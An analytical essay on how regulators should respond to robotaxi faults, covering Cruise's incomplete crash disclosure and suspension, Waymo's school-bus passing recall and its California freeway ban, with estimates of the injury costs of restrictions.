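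Cruise's account of the crash did more damage to its standing. Its staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the day after the crash. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. The firm found no proof they meant to deceive anyone, but it criticised the company's "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

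The DMV had already tried a milder limit in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed. On 24 October the DMV suspended both permits that let Cruise's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public to share roads with and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver aboard. Two days later it paused driverless service across the country. The DMV said it would restore the permits once Cruise met its requirements, but Cruise never got them back. In November 2024 the company admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the next month.

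If Cruise had fully described the dragging at the first meeting, the DMV would have known about one rare fault and could have tested the proposed correction. Because Cruise didn't, the DMV could no longer rely on the company's description of the correction, or of anything else. Regulators get mileage, crash narratives and test results mostly from the companies, so even a narrow limit, such as confining the cars to slow streets, would have depended on Cruise's reports. The loss of trust therefore justified a full suspension, though the driving fault alone probably didn't.

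The suspension also penalized passengers and other road users for the conduct of a few managers. If Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road caused some injuries. But a regulator that doubts a company's reports can't tell whether the company's cars are safer.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers nearby must stop and wait. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that didn't do so in September 2025. The car came out of a side street, passed close to children who were getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and drove past the sign. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, concerned that cars driving this way could raise the risk of injury.

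The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 violations by late November. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations.

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had designed the cars not to block priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. The rule against blocking buses predated the release and had not caused this problem before.

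Waymo updated the software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions, and said the cars could still detect and avoid children while passing a bus. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told NPR that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". The company said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

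The district wanted more than an update, and asked Waymo to stop driving in Austin when children travel to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo evidently didn't, because the district repeated the request in January. By then the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The latest were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all after the update.

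The violation on 12 January had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote employee to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past. No change to the rule about blocking buses could have prevented this. The employee was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad doesn't explain the mistake either.

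Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with people. But a district police official told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is hard on the company, because its fleet meets far more school buses than one person does. Still, one fine seems to stop most people from doing it again, whereas a fleet keeps making a mistake until engineers have found every cause.

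On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a small blog whose author read the filing.

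Austin's violations don't account for that majority. Five happened in November and five more between then and mid-January, so at most ten of the city's 24 came after the update was complete. Unless NHTSA counts incidents differently, most of those it recorded after the update must have happened outside Austin or after mid-January 2026.

According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this. If true, it would be a marked change from 12 citations in seven weeks, although the period includes the summer holidays. A car can also pass a bus without getting a ticket, as one did on 22 September 2025 in the first case Waymo identified.

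A query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, though it isn't a finding. The agency never withdrew permission, so it has set no condition for restoring it. The Austin district, which was best placed to see the danger, could issue $300 tickets and ask for a halt.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, and the next spring its cars began driving into lanes that road crews had closed. This table's dates up to June come from another Waymo recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Those from October on come mostly from Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported the return of freeway rides in July.

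| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix six times; the company restricted freeway driving while it made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars |
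| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software, and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June |
| Late July | Freeway rides began to return |
| From 1 October | Cars entered closed lanes 11 more times |
| 6 November | Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars drove through coned-off roadworks (included in the 11) |
| 11 November | The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |

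Waymo said in its filing that the cars failed to recognise the work zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault. In both cases, the car gave a reasonable aim, such as letting a bus through or avoiding a hazard, more weight than a rule that should have come first. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Philip Koopman suspects another cause. He thinks Waymo's cars have mishandled details such as a gap between two cones since the company moved to an "end-to-end" neural network. This fits the entries in May, though Koopman was judging from outside the company.

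The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering places where people were working. In one of the two incidents it cited, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A department spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that both incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May entries.

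Reports give different dates for the Burlingame incident. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives 5 November, the day before Waymo changed its operating limits. Infobae dates three entries to 9 November, after the change, but doesn't name the road. If these were the same three cars, the later date would count more heavily against Waymo, because it would mean Waymo's newest precaution had failed.

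The order modifies both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It said it was working with California to resume its driverless freeway service, which it has stopped in other states too. Potter also quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after at least 24 entries in seven months, even though several happened on the same night.

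To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken "effective corrective actions". CBS News reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The department hasn't said publicly how much evidence would be enough. By 25 November Waymo had announced a new recall of about 4,500 cars over the 11 entries, and the ban was still in force. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the California Teamsters, a union, want the state to revoke Waymo's licence.

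### What a restriction costs in injuries

Waymo's overall record is the best argument against all these limits. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is still falling. If its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road may lead to more injuries.

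Waymo's rates allow a rough estimate for city streets. To the end of 2025, it reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.90 for average human drivers in the same areas. Each million miles that moved from its cars to those drivers would therefore add

$$3.90 - 0.71 \approx 3.2$$

injury crashes. The edition to June 2026, with rates of 0.67 and 3.77, gives 3.1.

That figure is probably too high, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and nobody would need to drive those miles if the passengers drove their own cars. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco may also be too high. If the human crash rate there is as low as the insurance institute's figures suggest, Waymo's reduction across its areas is 71%, and the overall benchmark falls to about 2.3.

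| What replaces a million Waymo miles | Human injury crashes | Waymo injury crashes avoided | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million human-driven miles, at Waymo's benchmark | 3.77 | 0.67 | 3.1 |
| Half a million human-driven miles, at Waymo's benchmark | 1.89 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Half a million human-driven miles, at the lower benchmark | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, which would further reduce the number of added injury crashes. Others would hail a taxi with a human driver, who also drives empty miles between fares, which would raise the number. But even the lowest row shows an increase in crashes. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so suspending its whole fleet would add somewhere between 2 and 12 injury crashes a week.

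This arithmetic doesn't apply to freeways, because both rates exclude them. Under a ban, some passengers may drive their own cars on the freeway, and others may take a Waymo on city streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* predicts longer rides and higher fares. The DMV would need freeway crash rates for both Waymo and human drivers to know whether the ban adds or prevents injuries, but Waymo hasn't driven enough freeway miles for a reliable comparison.

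The school-hours halt that Austin wanted can be checked more directly. Suppose Waymo drives 200,000 miles a week in Austin (an invented figure), spread evenly over day and night. Halting for four hours each school day would remove 20 of the week's 168 hours of driving, which comes to about 860,000 miles over a 36-week school year. By the figures in the table, the halt would add between 0.4 and 2.7 injury crashes a year.

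After the November update, the district recorded five more violations in about two months, or roughly 30 a school year. For the halt to prevent as many injuries as it caused, each violation would need to have between a 1% and 9% chance of injuring somebody. The true chance is probably lower, since the district's 24 violations apparently hurt nobody. But many injury crashes are minor, while a car that hits a child crossing to a bus may kill her, so a city could reasonably give that injury more weight. The city could also ask for a narrower limit. Since bus routes and timetables are known in advance, Waymo could keep its cars off streets where buses are picking up children and continue driving everywhere else.

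### Reasons to act before anyone is hurt

A regulator can usually have a fault in Waymo's cars removed without banning the cars. The comparison with human drivers leaves out this option because it covers only two cases, Waymo's cars as they are and no Waymo cars at all. If a fix or a narrow restriction removes the danger and leaves the rest of the service running, the people the service protects lose very little.

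It also matters who bears the risk. Road workers and children at bus stops gain nothing from a stranger's ride, so putting them in more danger to make passengers safer would shift risk from the passengers to them. Waymo's good record with pedestrians comes from city streets, so it doesn't show how safe its cars are around people repairing a freeway at night. Unions and road workers' associations warn, according to Infobae, that crews often avoid accidents by making eye contact with a driver, which they can't do with a driverless car.

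A fault that survives a correction is also more worrying than a new one. When Waymo recalled its cars in June, it could say that it had found the cause of the freeway entries and was removing it. To say the same after October, it would have had to admit that its first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. The DMV had less reason to accept a second promise than the first, even if both were honest.

The weakest part of Waymo's defence is that nobody was hurt. If each entry into a work zone has a chance $p$ of ending in a collision, the chance of 24 entries without one is $(1-p)^{24}$. Setting this at 5% gives the highest value of $p$ that the record doesn't rule out with 95% confidence:

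$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 12\%$$

Twenty-four entries without a collision are therefore compatible with a rate of one collision in every eight or nine entries. The true rate is likely to be much lower, but several of these cars entered the same closure on the same night, so the record is weaker evidence than 24 separate occasions would be. Eleven entries in 40 days is about 100 a year. At that pace, even a 1% chance of a collision per entry would mean a 63% chance of at least one collision within a year.

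Speed makes such a collision dangerous. At 65 mph a car covers about 95 feet a second, so it would travel nearly 480 feet while a remote employee took five seconds to answer a question. The Tesla that drove into closed lanes in Fairfield in October, apparently with its driver asleep, seriously injured two police officers. A regulator that waits for injury statistics before it restricts freeway driving will act only after people have been hurt in crashes like that one.

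Near misses can also mislead, because people film robotaxis and share the clips, while a human driver who enters a closed lane attracts no attention unless he hits something. If human drivers enter closed lanes more often per mile than Waymo's cars do, the ban may protect road workers less than it seems to. Nobody appears to have published that comparison. Waymo could strengthen its case by measuring how often other vehicles enter the closures that its own cars pass.

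### A narrow limit or a full suspension

A narrow limit works only if the fault is confined to conditions that a car can reliably avoid. The DMV's freeway ban easily meets this condition because a car can use a map to identify freeways. Waymo's change of 6 November was narrower, meant to keep cars away from closures while leaving other freeways open. But it depended on knowing where the closures were, and crews can move cones within minutes. Three days later, three cars drove through cones. The DMV's ban keeps cars off miles of open freeway, but it doesn't rely on the ability that had failed.

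The company also has to be honest about what its cars do. Waymo reported the three entries of 9 November to NHTSA, and its recall filings describe faults that outsiders could hardly have diagnosed. That is a good reason to treat it more leniently than Cruise, because punishing frank reports as severely as concealment would encourage companies to conceal failures.

A full suspension makes sense when the fault could appear anywhere, nobody knows its cause, or the regulator can't trust the company's account. None of these clearly applied to the freeway entries. Stopping all of Waymo's driving in California would have ended mostly safe city driving and put many passengers back into cars driven by people, without protecting any more freeway workers than the ban did. The attempt to pass the highway patrol is a partial exception, because police direct traffic on city streets too. If Waymo's cars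 began ignoring them there, the case for a wider limit would be much stronger.

Koopman welcomed the freeway order, which he told The New York Times was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He expected it to hurt Waymo's airport business most. A limit that costs a company money while the rest of its service continues gives it a strong reason to fix the fault, and enough income to do so. California's newer rules make such intermediate penalties easier to use. Cars must stay out of an area closed for a public emergency, and a company whose cars don't may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

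Lifting a limit takes as much care as imposing it. Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but test driving without incident takes a long time to prove anything. At the autumn pace of 11 entries in 40 days, the full fleet would have to drive for about 11 days without an entry before chance became an unlikely explanation, and for longer if entries come in clusters. A test fleet that drives a twentieth as far would need more than seven months. Staged closures on a track, with awkwardly placed cones and gaps that a car might drive through, would produce the same evidence in days. The DMV could choose the layouts and keep them secret until the test.

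Passing the tests once shouldn't be enough to keep permission permanently. A routine software release introduced the school-bus fault in cars that had previously waited properly. A regulator that restores permission can require the company to repeat the tests on every later release before installing it in cars that carry the public.
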